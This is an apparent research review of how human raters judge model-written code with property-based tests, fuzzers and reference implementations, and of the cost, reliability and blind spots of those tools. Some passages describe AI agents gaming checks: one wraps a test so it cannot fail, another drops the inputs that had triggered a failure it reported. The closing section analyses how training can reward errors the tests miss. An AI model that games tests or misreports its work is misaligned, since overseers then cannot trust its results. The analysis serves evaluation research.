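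Zhong and colleagues also report 91% accuracy in a simulation, but they treated the original Spider queries as correct and simulated a user who always chose the right answer. The real students found the work boring and sometimes laborious. One item required adding 170,115 and 50,456. Another was a question about how many friends Kyle has, although the database contained two students called Kyle.

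### Generated tests with the wrong answers

Testers in two earlier experiments had far more generated tests but didn't find more bugs. In *Does Automated Unit Test Generation Really Help Software Testers?*, Fraser, Staats and colleagues (2015) gave 97 people, mostly students, Java classes that each contained five faults inserted by a tool. Testers had an hour per class to write tests that would fail because of the faults. Some wrote all their tests by hand, and others started from a suite generated by EvoSuite, a tool that tries to cover every branch.

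EvoSuite has no specification, so it runs the class and records whatever the class returns as the expected output. For the faulty merge function, a tool like this would write a test that checks that [1,10],[2,3] gives [1,3]. The test passes, so it exposes the bug only if the tester notices that the expected output is wrong and changes it to [1,10].

Coverage rose sharply for most classes. In the second experiment, test suites for a class representing command-line options covered an average of 82% of branches with EvoSuite and 19% without it. But the testers with EvoSuite found an average of 0.33 of the class's five faults, compared with 0.58 for those without it. Neither experiment showed a statistically significant difference in the number of faults found for any class in which the two groups' results varied.

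In the first experiment, the inputs in the initial EvoSuite suites could have exposed 2.6 to 3.0 of the five faults per class if testers had corrected every wrong expected output, but testers found only 0.4 to 2.3. On one class, testers spent 20 to 30 minutes working through the generated suite, roughly three minutes per test, before they began adding many tests.

People using EvoSuite, TiCoder and APEL all had to decide whether outputs were right. The tools differed mainly in how many outputs people had to judge and what help they got. TiCoder's users judged two tests, and the computer applied their answers to all five programs. Each of APEL's users answered up to three questions per item about databases on which the candidate queries disagreed, and the computer used the answers to work out the most probable query. EvoSuite's users had to check dozens of outputs that the tool had already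 recorded as correct, with no disagreement to show which were suspicious.

The Java classes were also longer than TiCoder's functions, and Fraser and colleagues measured the tests people wrote rather than whether they would approve the code. But their result shows that a rater gains little from thousands of generated inputs if someone still has to check every output. With a property or a reference implementation, the rater judges only the counterexamples.

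### Watching values as the code runs

A tool can also help people judge outputs by making them easier to see. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested an editor that shows the value of each variable next to the code and updates it after every edit. Eight participants had this display, while another nine could run the code and print values themselves. Each participant did two tasks, with five model-written programs and ten minutes for each task.

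One task was to find the most common pair of adjacent letters in a string and, if there was a tie, return the pair that comes first alphabetically. None of the five programs handled ties correctly. Three of the nine people without the display submitted a faulty solution without noticing the error. One had never run the code, and the other two had tried a single program on the given input. One of them also trusted a comment that the code resolved ties alphabetically.

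Nobody with the display made this mistake. Five of the eight noticed the problem because they could see, partway through the calculation, that several pairs had the same count, which the final output alone would not have shown.

In the other task, which used a table of data about dogs, three people without the display ran out of time before working out which programs were right. All six failures across the two tasks therefore occurred without the display. But in each task, the difference between three failures out of nine and none out of eight could easily arise by chance (p = 0.206). People with the display reported significantly lower mental load on the dog data, but not on the letter pairs.

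*Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (2026) is a newer and even smaller study that uses a much stronger model, GPT-5.4. It compares a new way of guiding people through model-written code with earlier methods, including TiCoder. Feedback from the eight participants led to a correct program more often with the new method. The study measures the program after it has been revised, but a rater usually has to judge a program as it is, so the result is weak evidence of how often raters would approve incorrect code.

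### Do passed tests make people read less?

A rater who sees that a program has passed 10,000 tests may read it less carefully. The closest evidence for this comes from the live display. Ferdowsi and colleagues measured time spent reading code by the share of time people spent in the panel that listed the programs. On the dog data, the median was 14% for people with the display and 30% for people without it. The difference was significant for this task but not for the letter pairs. One participant said they had hardly looked at the code and had watched the values instead.

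Reading less did not lead to more errors in that study, but the display showed what the program computed at each step, which is much more informative than a count of passed tests. In TiCoder's study, people were somewhat more confident with tests than without, but they were also more accurate, so there is no sign that the tests made them overconfident.

The EvoSuite experiments are more concerning. A configuration mistake in the first one made many of the generated tests for one class expect an error unrelated to the class's purpose. None of the testers reported the problem. They deleted some tests but mostly kept trying to repair the suite, even though it covered less code than the suites other people wrote from scratch. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, raters were also reassured when wrong programs passed a few tests, but the raters had written those tests themselves.

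Even if passed tests make people read less, a tool can still reduce wrong approvals overall. Suppose a rater catches 50% of wrong programs without a tool, but only 30% of those that pass the tool's tests. If the tool reports 60% of wrong programs and the rater rejects all of those, the share of wrong programs approved falls from 50% to 0.4 × 0.7, or 28%. With these invented numbers, the tool helps if it reports more than about 29% of wrong programs.

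The effect is the opposite for the kinds of errors that the tool almost never reports. For these, wrong approvals would rise from 50% to 70%. An average over all errors would hide this increase, so a study of over-reliance has to measure these errors separately.

### The missing experiment

A limited search of papers since 2025 on generated tests and property-based tests found no experiment that gave raters one of the three tools and measured how often they approved incorrect code. One may exist. The studies above can't substitute for it because their participants chose among candidates, wrote test suites or edited code, and most of the samples were small.

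A direct experiment could keep the task used by Wen and colleagues, with one program and ten minutes per rating. It would randomly assign each rating to one of four conditions: the rater's own tests only, a fuzzer that checks for crashes, a property-based test, or a comparison with a reference implementation. The experimenters would prepare the tools themselves, so that the results show how much the reports help raters and not how well raters write generators. They would have to do this before seeing the programs, because otherwise they might choose properties that fit the known bugs.

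The programs should come from a current model, and about half should be wrong. A large hidden test suite and an expert without a time limit would establish which programs are wrong. The experiment should mainly measure the share of wrong programs that raters approve and the share of correct programs that they reject, since false alarms could lead raters to approve fewer wrong programs but reject more correct ones. The experimenters should also record how long raters spend reading the code.

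The fuzzer condition would test for over-reliance without deceiving anyone. Many wrong programs never crash, so raters would see a truthful report that thousands of inputs caused no crash. If they approved these programs more often than raters without a tool, the report would have misled them.

Another useful comparison is with a rule that approves every program for which the tool reports no failure. If raters with the tool judge correctness no more accurately than this rule, developers could use the tool's result for correctness instead of asking raters.

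Such an experiment would have to be much larger than most of those above. Each condition would need about 290 independent ratings of wrong programs to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 20% in the share that raters approve, at the 5% significance level. With four conditions and as many ratings of correct programs as of wrong ones, the total is about 2,300 ratings, or nearly 390 hours at ten minutes each. In practice the experiment would need more, because ratings by the same person, or of programs for the same problem, are not independent.

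## Does the set-up fit into a rating's time limit?

In the experiment proposed above, the experimenters prepare the tools. In everyday rating, a rater with ten minutes per program, as in the study by Wen and colleagues, usually can't do all of that work. The tools can fit into that limit if the rating platform (the organisation that hands out the programs) prepares them beforehand with a language model's help and the rater only inspects failures. Whether this is worthwhile depends mainly on how many ratings share one set-up and how many of the programs are wrong.

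### Five kinds of work

| Work | How often it arises | Who can best do it |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Once per type of program | Platform, with a language model's help |
| Generator | Once per task | Language model, with a check by the platform |
| Oracle | Once per task | Language model, with a careful check by a person |
| Machine time | For every answer | Platform's computers, before the rating starts |
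| Inspection of failures | For every failure that matters | Rater |

The harness is the easiest part to share between tasks. For short Python functions, a few lines that import the answer and call it with a time limit will work for almost any task. Naziri and colleagues needed more for databases, compilers and system software. Their database harness, for example, starts a server, sends it a query and returns the rows. They wrote each of the three harnesses in about 30 minutes with a language model's help, and the three totalled 511 lines of Python. In the study's main comparison, each harness served 60 features across two programs, so preparation took about half a minute per feature.

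Oracles vary much more in size. The containment rule for merged intervals takes two lines. For cronie, a Unix program that runs jobs at set times, the language model wrote a 92-line oracle that uses the manual's rules to calculate when a job should run. It exposed a real fault: cronie listed a Monday run for a job that should run every second day of the week starting on Sunday. But a rater could hardly check those 92 lines and judge the program within ten minutes.

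Machine time is rarely a problem for short functions. Running thousands of inputs usually takes seconds, and in the study by Ravi and Coblenz, 20 inputs were enough to catch 76% of the mutations that the tests detected. Tests that must query a server or compile a program for every input are slower. Naziri and colleagues ran each program's tests for 30 minutes on 20 processor cores, which is 20 core-minutes per feature. A platform can run the tests before the rater opens the task, which adds to the computing bill but uses none of the rater's ten minutes.

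Inspecting a failure is harder to do outside the rating time, because the rater has to decide whether the task text rules out the output. This can be quick when the inputs are small. TiCoder's users judged two tests and chose among the candidate programs in under five minutes on average.

### Newcomers and fuzzers

Without a prepared set-up, even people with training in computer science struggle with general-purpose fuzzers. In *A Qualitative Usability Evaluation of the Clang Static Analyzer and libFuzzer*, Plöger, Meier and Smith (2021) studied 32 master's students and six competitors in Capture the Flag security contests. Participants had severe trouble getting libFuzzer to run at all. Most ran the Clang Static Analyzer, which looks for errors in code without executing it, with no significant problems.

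The same researchers then compared the two most popular fuzzers, libFuzzer and AFL, in *A Usability Evaluation of AFL and libFuzzer with CS Students* (Plöger, Meier and Smith, 2023). They gave 47 computer science students up to 20 hours each, which is 120 times a ten-minute limit, and only 17 finished all the tasks. AFL did better overall, but even the successful students found some of the necessary steps complex and confusing.

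Developers as well as students have this problem. In the dissertation *On the Usability of Coverage-Based Fuzzing of C/C++ Programs*, Plöger (2024) repeated the comparison with freelance developers, and the results supported the earlier ones for both fuzzers. *The Human Side of Fuzzing* sorts the difficulties found in 829 randomly chosen GitHub issues about fuzzing into 39 types, of which the usability of fuzzers is the most common.

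Raters always test code that someone else wrote. A separate study in Plöger's dissertation found no evidence of a practical difference between fuzzing one's own code and fuzzing other people's.

All of Plöger's studies used C and C++ programs, which a user normally has to compile specially for a coverage-guided fuzzer. A rater who tests a Python function with Hypothesis avoids that step. The studies are good evidence against giving raters an unprepared fuzzer, but they don't show how long a rater would need to add a property to a ready-made test page.

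*Human in the Loop for Fuzz Testing* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 44 papers in which people take part in fuzzing. People mostly influence a run through preparation, such as choosing the first inputs, and then watch it on charts and dashboards. Writing a robust harness often takes deep expertise. During a run, a few tools let an analyst reorder the queue of inputs, but the review found none that let people change how the fuzzer executes them.

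Some of these systems require much less from people than writing a harness. One lets assistants propose new starting inputs after reading the program's logs, and another lets testers add meaningful inputs, such as login details, to an automatic run. A rater could similarly add one nested pair of intervals to the merge function's inputs. This takes seconds and requires no knowledge of the tool, but the pair will expose the bug only if an oracle checks the result.

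Yu and colleagues' review leaves out oracle design and studies in which people only inspect the final results, although a rater's judgment matters most in designing oracles and inspecting results. They also report that research on human involvement has declined as language models take over roles that researchers had intended for experts.

### Sharing one set-up over many ratings

If the set-up for a task takes S minutes and serves n ratings, it adds S/n minutes to each rating. A 30-minute set-up adds 1.5 minutes per rating if people rate 20 answers to the same task. If they rate only one, it adds the full 30 minutes, which is three times a ten-minute limit. To keep the added time to two minutes per rating, the platform needs 15 ratings per task.

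Many data collections have fewer answers per problem. Wen and colleagues had two programs per problem, so a 30-minute set-up for each problem would have added 15 minutes per program. In the NVIDIA collection described earlier, three to five people judged each pair of answers, so a shared 30-minute set-up would add 6 to 10 minutes per rating. Having several people rate the same answer reduces the set-up time per rating just as well as having more answers to rate.

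If the tools are prepared in advance, the set-up doesn't use up any of the rater's time limit, even when it is done for a single rating. But the platform still has to pay for that work. Half an hour of preparation before a ten-minute rating means 40 minutes of paid work instead of 10.

For one set-up to serve several answers, they must also all accept the same kind of input. Exercises that specify a function's name and arguments guarantee this. If a user asks for a script that tidies up a folder of photos, one answer may take the folder's name on the command line, while another has the user enter it in a window. The rule that no photo may disappear applies to both, but each needs its own harness.

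### What language models change

Language models can draft most of the set-up. The developers of Hypothesis offer a command that has a coding agent read a program, look for properties, write the tests, run them and examine any failures. Hypothesis also has an older feature, the ghostwriter, which writes tests from fixed rules without a language model.

In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues tried an agent of this kind on 100 Python packages. The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.1, worked through 933 modules and wrote 984 bug reports. On average, each module took 8.8 minutes and cost $5.87. One real bug was in a function that should split a dictionary into chunks but kept returning the first chunk. The agent found it by testing whether the chunks could be recombined into the original dictionary.

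Two of the researchers reviewed 50 reports and judged 28 to be real bugs (56%, 95% confidence interval 42% to 70%). They would have sent only 16 of the 50 to the package's maintainers. Their agreement was low before they discussed their differences (κ = 0.31), so even people with plenty of time found it hard to say whether a failure was a bug.

Maaz and colleagues calculate from these figures that each real bug cost $9.93 to find. They call this an upper bound because developers who know their own code could direct the agent better. But the 50 reports came from the 80% that a language model had scored highest. If a smaller share of the lowest-scoring fifth are real bugs, as the scoring was meant to ensure, the cost per real bug in this run was higher than $9.93.

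The calculation also leaves out the reviewers' time. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes how three outside experts reviewed the most serious candidates when the team later prepared reports for maintainers. The review averaged one hour per bug, and the team dropped any bug that an expert was unsure about. The team describes this as more laborious than an ordinary code review. Even so, people took far longer than a rater has to check a report that the agent had produced in minutes.

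In October 2026, Naziri and colleagues used the same agent with a newer model, Claude Opus 5. They stopped each session after 15 minutes. Writing the tests cost about $2.20 per feature, or about 11 cents per rating if 20 ratings share the tests for one task. For comparison, the raters hired by Wen and colleagues could earn $9 for a single correct verdict.

GLM-5.3-Flash, a cheaper model with openly available weights, wrote tests for the same 300 features for $12.9 in total, or about 4 cents per feature. Its tests covered fewer branches than those by Opus 5. The researchers classified failures only for Opus 5's tests, so it is unclear whether the cheaper tests also raise more false alarms.

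Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 30 failures and judged nine to be real (30%, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.7% to 47.9%). Proptest-AI, the simpler tool in the study, is given only the documentation and never runs its own tests. Four of its 30 sampled failures were real (13%, with an interval of 5.3% to 29.7%). The intervals overlap widely, and Naziri and colleagues say the samples are too small to confirm a difference between the tools.

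Language models can also write good generators. In the experiment by Vikram and Padhye, a coding agent's generators reached significantly higher branch coverage than human-written ones for four of seven Java libraries.

The Hypothesis developers report that when models write tests, they tend to restrict inputs needlessly, for instance by limiting the length of a list when the property should hold for any length. Explicit instructions reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

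Models also write tests based on a wrong idea of what a program should do. One model tested a function that calculates the date of Easter by checking that the result was always a Sunday. The function can calculate Easter by the older Julian calendar, but it always gives the date in the modern one, where that date may fall on another weekday. The model reported a bug, and the maintainers replied that the behaviour was intended.

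A faulty test can also pass every time. In one run by Maaz and colleagues, the agent wrapped a whole test in code that caught every error, so the test could not fail. When the agent reviewed its work, it removed the wrapper and found a bug. A platform can catch such tests automatically by running them on a few deliberately broken programs before any rater sees a result.

In the study by Naziri and colleagues, an agent found a failure and described it in its report, but the final test no longer generated the inputs that had triggered the failure. Platforms should therefore keep the agent's reports as well as its final tests.

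What the model reads is especially important for rating. Of the tests that Naziri and colleagues examined, 78% checked a property stated in the documentation and 14% checked one taken from the code itself. Taking properties from code is reasonable for established software, but with a new answer it risks recording a bug as correct behaviour, as Daikon and EvoSuite can. A model that reads only the task text avoids this risk, and the same tests can be used on every other answer to the task.

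### How often an alarm is right

The rates of 56%, 30% and 13% come from mature software, in which users have already found most of the obvious bugs. NumPy, one of the tested packages, has more than 500 million downloads a month. When a program rarely fails, a large share of alarms will be false even if the tool is accurate, so these rates may not mean that many or most alarms are false in other code.

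Suppose a tool flags 80% of faulty programs and 5% of correct ones. If 20 of 1,000 programs are faulty, it flags 16 of them along with 49 correct programs, so only about 25% of its alarms are right. If 500 are faulty, it flags 400 of them along with 25 correct programs, so about 94% of its alarms are right.

This is Bayes' rule. If π is the share of faulty programs, d the share of these that the tool detects, and f the share of correct programs that it wrongly flags, then

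P(faulty | alarm) = πd / (πd + (1 - π)f)

The same assumptions also determine how often a program without an alarm is faulty:

| Faulty programs | Alarm is right | Program without an alarm is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 80% | 5% |
| 50% | 94% | 17% |

When many programs are wrong, a rater can nearly always trust an alarm, but a run without an alarm is much less reassuring. The experiment by Wen and colleagues was close to the bottom row, because the initial model solved only about 35% of the problems. Current models get more programs right, so raters are moving towards the top row. As models improve, more of raters' inspection time will have to go to false alarms.

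The assumed 5% may also be optimistic. In the SAFuzz study, fuzzing every program for the same amount of time detected 73% of the faulty programs and flagged about 18% of the correct ones. At those rates, an alarm is right about 80% of the time if half of the programs are faulty, and about 8% of the time if 2% are.

The rates reported by Maaz and by Naziri can't be used directly in this formula because they describe individual reports or failures, and one program can produce many of these. The rates also depend on how strictly the agent had already discarded doubtful failures.

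Further filtering can make the remaining alarms much more reliable. Naziri and colleagues had a second agent discard false alarms from the first agent's tests, then read and reproduced each remaining bug themselves before reporting it. Maintainers rejected only 3 of 180 reports, though 68 were still awaiting an answer. The researchers did not review the failures the second agent discarded. In rating, a real failure among them could lead to a wrong approval.

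Another drawback of sharing a set-up is that its mistakes affect how every answer to the task is tested. The formula treats false alarms as evenly spread over all correct programs, but a wrong property can fail every correct answer to one task. If 10 of 20 answers are correct, one wrong property may produce 10 false alarms. Whoever inspects the first one can correct the property and rerun the tests on all 20 answers. If raters work separately and can't report a faulty property, they may reject all 10 correct answers.

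### Which preparation pays

A rater with ten minutes, one short program and no help should not set up a coverage-guided fuzzer. With a prepared page that contains the harness and a few common generators, the rater only has to write a property or try a handful of awkward inputs. For a task like merging intervals, this probably fits into the time limit, although none of these studies timed it.

Having the platform use a language model to draft the tests from the task text beforehand can be worthwhile even for one rating, because it costs around $2, less than a rater's time in a study like that of Wen and colleagues. The platform can automatically check that the tests fail on broken programs and, if it has a trusted solution, that they pass on it. Without a trusted solution, the rater has to consider whether each alarm comes from a fault in the test or in the program.

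If a task will get about 15 ratings or more, it makes sense for one person to spend half an hour on the oracle, either checking the properties or writing a slow reference implementation. People often misjudge properties when they have only seconds for each one, so one careful check is likely to help more than a hurried check by every rater. It also makes sense to spend more of that time on the oracle than on the generator. Of the 180 bugs that Naziri and colleagues reported, 156 were wrong results and 24 were crashes, hangs or uncaught errors. Crashes may be more common, though, in new code than in software that others have already fuzzed.

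A specialised harness, such as one for a database server, is worth building when the platform is likely to have many tasks of the same type. For a single request, expert review without a tool may take less time.

A rater with two minutes barely has time to read the task text and work through one small counterexample. For ratings that short, the platform should have someone else confirm each counterexample beforehand and should show the rater only the input, the program's output and the part of the task that the output violates.

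## What can the tools not judge?

Even a well-prepared tool can only check outputs against a property or a reference implementation, and many requests allow neither. For example, no rule separates a pleasant web page from a dull one. A program can also give the right outputs and still be a poor answer, perhaps because nobody else could maintain it. When maintainers of open-source projects reviewed model-written changes that had passed the projects' tests, they would have rejected roughly half. Tests can also fail correct programs, so a rater can't rely on a pass or a failure alone.

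### Requests with no single right answer

Some requests leave the behaviour open, as the merge task does for touching intervals. A rater can still have a good reason to prefer joining them or keeping them apart. Joining two back-to-back meetings helps a user who wants to find free time in a calendar, but it loses information for one who wants to count meetings. The rater has to work out what this user probably wanted, and may favour an answer that states its assumption.

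The tools leave almost every judgement about interfaces and games to people. *BIGCODEARENA* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public website where people compare such programs by using them. A person types a request, two anonymous models each write a program, and the site runs both side by side. The person can click through the results and edit the code before choosing one program, a tie or "both bad". The site shows nothing until both programs have finished, so that speed doesn't influence the vote.

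In five months the site collected 14,123 conversations with ten models. The researchers kept 4,731 votes, all from conversations with at least two rounds in which the code had run. Nearly two thirds of the requests were for something to look at or play with: web design (36.1%), games (16.0%), creative coding (8.0%) and diagrams (3.1%). The rest were for problem solving (22.8%) and scientific computing (13.9%). The participants were unpaid volunteers, so paid raters may see a different mix of requests.

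One user asked for an event planner and, in the first round, filled in the form with placeholder details to see whether it worked. A property-based test could check that every event a user creates appears in the list. In the second round, the user complained that the interface was boring and asked for emojis and brighter colours, which no property covers.

Zhuo and colleagues argue that people need to see code run to judge it reliably. Their evidence comes from 15 language models that predicted human votes, first from the code alone and then with logs and screenshots as well. Thirteen of the models were more accurate with the logs and screenshots. GPT-4o improved from 54.6% to 63.8%, and the best model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, from 58.7% to 66.2%. InternVL3-78B fell from 57.3% to 46.8%. The study did not compare people who saw the programs run with people who only read the code.

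Some improvement was to be expected, because the voters had seen the programs run and the screenshots gave the models part of the same information. The result shows that what a program does on screen influences votes, but not that the votes became more correct.

Two experienced programmers also voted again on 470 of the comparisons, with up to ten minutes for each. After using both programs carefully, they agreed with the original votes in 80.4% and 86.0% of cases, and with each other in 83.2%. Most disagreements arose because both programs ran but handled inputs or error messages differently.

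Arena runs a similar site for web applications, Code Arena, where people compare functionality, usability, fidelity to the request, design and taste. Automated tests can check much of the functionality, such as whether a button saves a file, but they can't determine whether a page is attractive.

### Half a minute of clicking

Trying a program once is not systematic testing. Zhuo and colleagues recorded 5,557 sessions in which people used an interface, and 72% lasted 30 seconds or less. Sessions in React, a common framework for web pages, averaged 12 keyboard events and about 6 clicks. If each of these 18 actions had an independent 1% chance of triggering a fault, the user would see the fault in only 17% of sessions.

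Interfaces also have state, so the effect of an action depends on earlier ones. An event planner might work until someone deletes an event and then creates another with the same name. Ten possible actions allow a million sequences of six, of which a person tries one or two. A generator can draw sequences of actions instead of single inputs, and a property can require that an event stays in the list until the user deletes it. This requires a harness that can operate the interface, which is more work to write than a call to a Python function.

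Random behaviour causes a different problem. A common faulty card shuffle goes through the list and swaps each card with one at a random position anywhere in the list. For three cards, there are 27 equally likely sequences of swaps but only six orders. Since 27 is not divisible by 6, the orders can't all be equally likely. Three have a probability of 5/27 and three have 4/27, instead of 1/6 each.

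The biased shuffle always passes a test that the shuffled list contains the same cards. Comparing its output with that of a correct shuffle doesn't help either, because two correct shuffles of three cards produce different orders five times out of six. A statistical test on many runs can detect the bias. A chi-squared test at the 5% level needs about 1,040 shuffles for an 80% chance of detecting it, and also flags a fair shuffling algorithm one time in twenty. Someone has to decide how much bias matters, which depends on whether the program deals cards in a casino or picks a song.

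### Changes that pass the tests and fail review

Raters also judge changes to large existing projects, which usually have extensive tests. In August 2025, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared such tests with manual review. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 tasks from the JavaScript library stdlib and Hypothesis itself. The tasks had taken the original developers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent's changes passed the developers' tests, which it had not seen, in 38% of runs.

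METR then reviewed one change for each of 15 tasks. None was ready to merge, including the four that had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had missing or substandard documentation, three had formatting or type problems, and two had other weaknesses, such as verbose or brittle code. In one, the main function was also wrong. Tests of behaviour can't detect the other defects, because they don't change the program's outputs.

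METR published one of the agent's functions, which cuts a piece out of a text. It counts the breaks between characters, adds one, and checks whether the total is zero. The total is always at least one, so the check can only confuse a reader. No input would produce a wrong output because of it, but a coverage report would mark the line after the check as never executed.

METR estimated that repairing the four changes would take 26 minutes each on average, but called its estimates very rough. Both projects are mature and have strict rules on documentation and style. A rater judging a short script for one user should not apply the same standard.

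METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is a larger study with newer models, up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project.) The study used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python projects, each with tests. Four maintainers of three of those projects reviewed 296 model-written changes, 265 of which had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

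The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and this time accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. Even then, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the models' changes that passed the tests. The reasons ranged from poor style to breaking other code and failing to fix the problem, so better tests would have caught some of these changes. METR stresses that the models had a single attempt with no feedback, and does not claim that they cannot produce acceptable work.

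Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of acceptable changes hardly rose, but fewer changes failed the tests and many more failed only on code quality. If this continues, raters of such changes will spend less of their time on wrong outputs and more on code quality.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a later model, Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers work at Cognition, which sells a coding agent, and had maintainers define what they would accept for 150 tasks. A change that misses any essential requirement scores zero. Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. These scores date from June 2026 and don't describe the newest models. Cognition's leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0, according to *FrontierCode 1.1*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

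In one task, the model had to route every warning in a C++ project through a new function. For multi-line warnings, Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error stream. The user sees the same text as with the accepted solution, so differential testing would find no difference. But if a developer later changed the function to write to a file, only the first line of each multi-line warning would go there.

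Some requirements beyond correct output are still easy to check automatically. FrontierCode limits which files a change may touch and how many lines it may add. It also runs the model's own tests on the old code, where they should fail, because a test that passes both before and after a repair is not evidence that the repair worked. *SWE-IF* (2025) defines 30 coding instructions that a program can check. Across 31 models, a score that combined these checks with correctness matched human preferences better than correctness alone. Such checks are not part of fuzzing, property-based testing or differential testing, but a platform can run them so that raters don't have to.

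### Correct programs that fail the tests

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the same collection that METR used. OpenAI picked 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers examined each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution, and in 18.8% they checked for behaviour that the task description never mentioned. Another 5.1% had other problems.

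In a task from the code checker pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The description doesn't mention that name, so a correct solution that calls the function something else fails before any output is compared. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one fault, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. Models often fixed the described fault and failed on the other two.

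Flawed tests can also reward prior knowledge of the codebase. The tests for one Django task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't specify. GPT-5.2 solved the task after recalling, in its written reasoning, that a later version of Django had introduced that parameter.

The audit covered tasks that a strong model had found difficult, so 59.4% is not the rate for the whole collection. It corresponds to about 82 of the 500 tasks, or at least 16%. Epoch AI put the share of invalid tasks at 5% to 10%. METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests and found a valid one for 1 of 27 problems. METR's figure measures something narrower, because its maintainers would also reject a change that worked but was badly written. The estimates differ too much to give a reliable rate, but all are above zero, even though experts had already screened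 the collection for this fault.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that advice after a second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter marked 286 of the benchmark's 731 tasks as suspicious. Language-model agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and software engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Nobody reviewed the tasks that the filter had passed, so more may be broken.

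Some tests were too strict, and others were so weak that an incomplete solution would pass. The engineers named weak tests as the main flaw in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents did so in 4.1%, the largest disagreement between the two groups.

Sometimes a test fails because of the environment it runs in, even though the program and the test are both correct. OpenAI notes that some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail depending on the operating system or the Python version. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives results for only the 484 of 500 tasks that Epoch has validated on its own machines.

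As models improve, correct programs make up a larger share of these failures, just as they do of the tools' false alarms. A failed check is therefore a reason to look at the program, and the rater should first find out what kind of failure it was. A wrong output on a valid input usually shows that the program is incorrect, but a missing name or package usually doesn't, since the program may never have run. The platform can fix the mismatch and rerun the test. Lu and colleagues automate this with a language model that adapts the tests to the names a solution uses.

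### What is left for the rater

| What the tool reports | What the rater still has to decide |
|---|---|
| A wrong output or a crash | Does the request cover this input, and how much would the fault matter to the user? |
| A missing name, file or package | Did the request ask for it? |
| A difference between two programs | Does the request favour either behaviour? |
| No failure | Did the tests cover what the user asked for, and is the code clear and limited to the request? |

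The rater also has to weigh these answers against each other. One program may be tidy but fail on nested intervals, while another handles them correctly but is hard to follow. No test result determines which is better. If the user will run the program once, correct output probably matters most. If a team will maintain the code for years, a bug with a one-line fix may be less serious than a structure that nobody understands. The platform's instructions should state which case applies, or raters will weigh the answers differently.

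Human judgments on these questions can be unreliable. The maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about a third of the changes their own projects had previously accepted, and the two experts who reviewed votes for Zhuo and colleagues often disagreed. Recording correctness separately from quality helps, as METR did by asking for the main reason for each rejection. Developers can then check the correctness ratings against test results and collect several opinions on quality, because there is nothing to check those against.

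## Can a trained model learn what the tools miss?

Separate correctness ratings are easy to check against test results, but they depend heavily on those results. If developers train a model on the ratings, a program with an error that the tools miss earns the same reward as a correct program. Training should then reduce the errors that the tools expose, but it may make some of the errors they miss more common. Experiments have shown that models learn to exploit weak automatic tests, but those experiments did not include human raters.

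### The argument

The argument has three premises:

1. Raters usually approve a program if the tools report no failure.
2. The tools miss certain kinds of error nearly every time. These are their blind spots.
3. Training makes the kinds of program that raters approve more frequent.

If all three are true, errors in the blind spots will make up a growing share of the errors that remain.

Raters can also read the code, and may reject a program that passed every test. The misses have to be systematic for a model to learn them. If a tool missed every faulty program with the same 20% probability, no kind of error would have an advantage over another. In practice, all answers to a task usually go through the same generator and oracle, so the tool misses the same errors each time.

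The most important limit is that training can only reinforce programs the policy sometimes writes, and it reinforces correct programs too. The outcome therefore depends on how often the policy writes correct programs and programs with hidden faults, and on how easily it learns to write more of each.

### What selection does to the mix of errors

Suppose a platform tests every merge program on 100 generated inputs, and raters approve whatever passes. A program that fails on a third of the inputs passes all 100 with probability (2/3)^100, or about 2 in 10^18, so raters never approve it in practice. A program that fails on one input in 10,000 passes with probability 0.9999^100, or 99%.

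A fault that rarely appears in testing can be common in use. For example, a merge program might go wrong whenever the same interval appears twice. The generator makes lists of zero to six intervals with endpoints from 1 to 320, which allows 51,040 different intervals. Its lists contain five pairs of intervals on average, so about one list in 10,000 has a duplicate. But a user's list of 500 intervals from the same range has 124,750 pairs, and about 91% of such lists contain a duplicate.

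As a crude model of training, assume that the policy's next answers have the same mix as the answers that raters approved. The starting shares here are invented:

| Kind of program | Before training | Approved | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 100% | 72% |
| Fails on a third of generated inputs | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Fails on duplicates | 20% | 99% | 28% |

The tool has raised the share of correct programs from 50% to 72%. But the duplicate fault has also become more common, and further rounds barely reduce it. After ten rounds, it still affects 27% of programs. By then nearly every program passes the tests, so developers can no longer use the pass rate to detect the errors that remain.

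The result is much worse for tasks that the policy rarely solves. If 5% of its programs are correct at the start and 20% have the duplicate fault, 80% have the fault after one round. Selection removes the visible errors but hardly changes the ratio of programs with the hidden fault to correct programs, which was already four to one before training.

Even a weak additional check makes a large difference over many rounds. Suppose raters also read each program that passes, and reject 20% of those with the duplicate fault and 5% of the correct ones. If the programs start with the shares in the table, the proportion with the fault falls to about 6% after ten rounds. This benefit disappears if raters stop reading when they see a report of passed tests.

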